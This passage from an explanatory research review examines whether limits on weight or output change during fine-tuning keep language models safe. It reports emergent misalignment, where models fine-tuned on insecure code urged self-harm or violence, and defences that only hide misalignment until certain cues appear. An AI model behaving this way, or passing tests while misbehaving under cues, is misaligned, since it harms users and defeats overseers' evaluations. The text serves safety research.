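By Pinsker's inequality, if two models' whole replies to a set of prompts have a KL divergence of D, the share of replies with any given property can differ by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02 for a set of harmful requests, an average of 0.0001 per token in 200-token replies, the share of harmful replies can rise by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantees a limit on behaviour itself, but only for that set of requests. A model fine-tuned on mathematics could have a divergence from the original model that is close to zero on mathematics problems but large on requests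 for help with a weapon.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, compared weight changes of similar size in different places. They used low-rank adapters, each the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. They kept A at its random starting values and trained only a tiny share of the entries of B, typically 10,000 out of about 20 million adapter weights in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They picked these entries either at random or by averaging each entry's gradient over a few dozen examples before training and taking the entries with the largest averages. Gradients of opposite sign cancel in this average, so an entry with gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 ranks below one with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1.

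They then trained Qwen models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. To measure the change in behaviour, they compared the 25 most likely next tokens before and after training and divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. If the lists share 20 tokens, for example, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67, and the change is 0.33. When they trained randomly chosen entries, the change stayed near zero, although the weights moved about as far as in the other versions. Relative to the distance moved, training the selected entries changed the predictions more than training a full adapter did.

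Accuracy followed the same pattern. The 1.5-billion-weight model solved 17.4 per cent of a set of competition problems before training, 18.8 per cent after training random entries, 43.6 per cent after training the selected ones and 41.4 per cent with a full adapter.

This contrast depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, training random entries raised the same model's average score from 53.0 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for a full adapter. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference between methods to how consistent the gradients are. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions in supervised training, so almost any subset of entries accumulated a useful change, whereas in reinforcement learning they were nearly at right angles and mostly cancelled out. The experiment concerned learning mathematics, not losing safety, but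 a limit on distance would have applied equally to the random and the selected entries.

### When narrow training causes broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and researchers have since produced it in many models and with bad advice on many subjects.

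It does not require a complicated change to the weights. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that adapters of rank 1 are enough, even in only a few layers of a model with half a billion weights. A rank-1 adapter reads one direction of the incoming activations and writes to one direction of the output:

change in output = (a · x) b

For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 5), the activation x = (2, 1) gives a · x = 2, and the adapter adds (0, 10) to the output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, while the matrix has about 16.8 million. A limit on rank therefore does not reliably keep the effects of narrow training narrow. These results are weaker evidence about a limit on distance, because a low rank does not limit how far the weights move.

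Soligo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues separately found directions in a model's activations that strengthen or weaken misaligned behaviour across subjects. If a single direction can have this effect, an adapter that can write to only one direction may be enough to produce it.

### Four kinds of defence compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether developers can prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The first version of their study compared Safe LoRA, a penalty on changes in activations, a KL penalty, and harmless examples mixed into the training data. Only the KL penalty and the harmless examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Safe LoRA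 had also protected Qwen2.5-7B poorly in tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, so its failure here may partly reflect the choice of model.

A later version of the study left out Safe LoRA and added other defences. The table gives averages over the four subjects for the 7-billion-weight model. The last column shows whether the model still learned what the data taught, which in this test was to give bad answers on the training subject. An ideal defence would leave that figure unchanged and reduce the other to zero.

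| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Harmless examples, 5% extra data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Specially selected harmless examples, 5% extra data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

For the last defence, Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than a misaligned one did. Mixing these examples into the training data trains the model to preserve good behaviour on ordinary questions, without limiting how far its weights or outputs may move. This worked better than trying to keep the model close to its starting point.

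The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment but also nearly halved what the model learned about its subject. Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence on the fine-tuning data, so the penalty discourages the changes that fine-tuning is meant to produce. They showed this with arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings, so that (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Accuracy reached 30 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0 with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty did no harm and accuracy rose from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent.

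Each figure for the four subjects comes from a single run, and the results depended strongly on how heavily the researchers weighted each penalty. A stronger activation penalty might have prevented more misalignment but also reduced learning. The protection can also be temporary. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Turner's group found that a model whose misalignment had been kept narrow by a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty.

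Low misalignment scores can also be misleading. Kaczér and colleagues used eight general questions in three formats each. Domingues and colleagues point out that results from such small sets depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The benchmark Domingues and colleagues built contains 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They applied it to eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also cite evidence that some defences only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues.

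### What a limit on distance can guarantee

If the weights do not move, the model's behaviour cannot change. For any one input where the network's answer is not exactly on the borderline, the weights can also move some distance in any direction without changing that answer. This distance is much like the certified radius of an image. In the two-weight network, the score for an input of 1 is the product of the weights, and the network refuses while this product is above 0.5. The nearest pair to (1, 1) with a product of 0.5 is about (0.71, 0.71), so the network still refuses this input if the weights move from (1, 1) by less than 0.41.

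From (10, 0.1), the safe distance is just under 0.05, although the two networks compute the same function. A limit of 0.1 on the distance moved would therefore guarantee the refusal in the first network but not in the second. The direction of the move matters just as much. From (10, 0.1), lowering the second weight by 0.05 brings the score down to the threshold, while the first weight would have to fall by 5 to do the same.

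Fixing the norms of the matrices, as the modular norm's developers recommend, would rule out this kind of rescaling and make distances easier to compare, but moving the weights in some directions would still change behaviour more than moving them the same distance in others. To turn a limit on distance into a guarantee for a language model, a developer would have to know how sensitive the outputs are to movement in the worst direction, and by how large a margin the model refuses each harmful request, including those nobody has tried.
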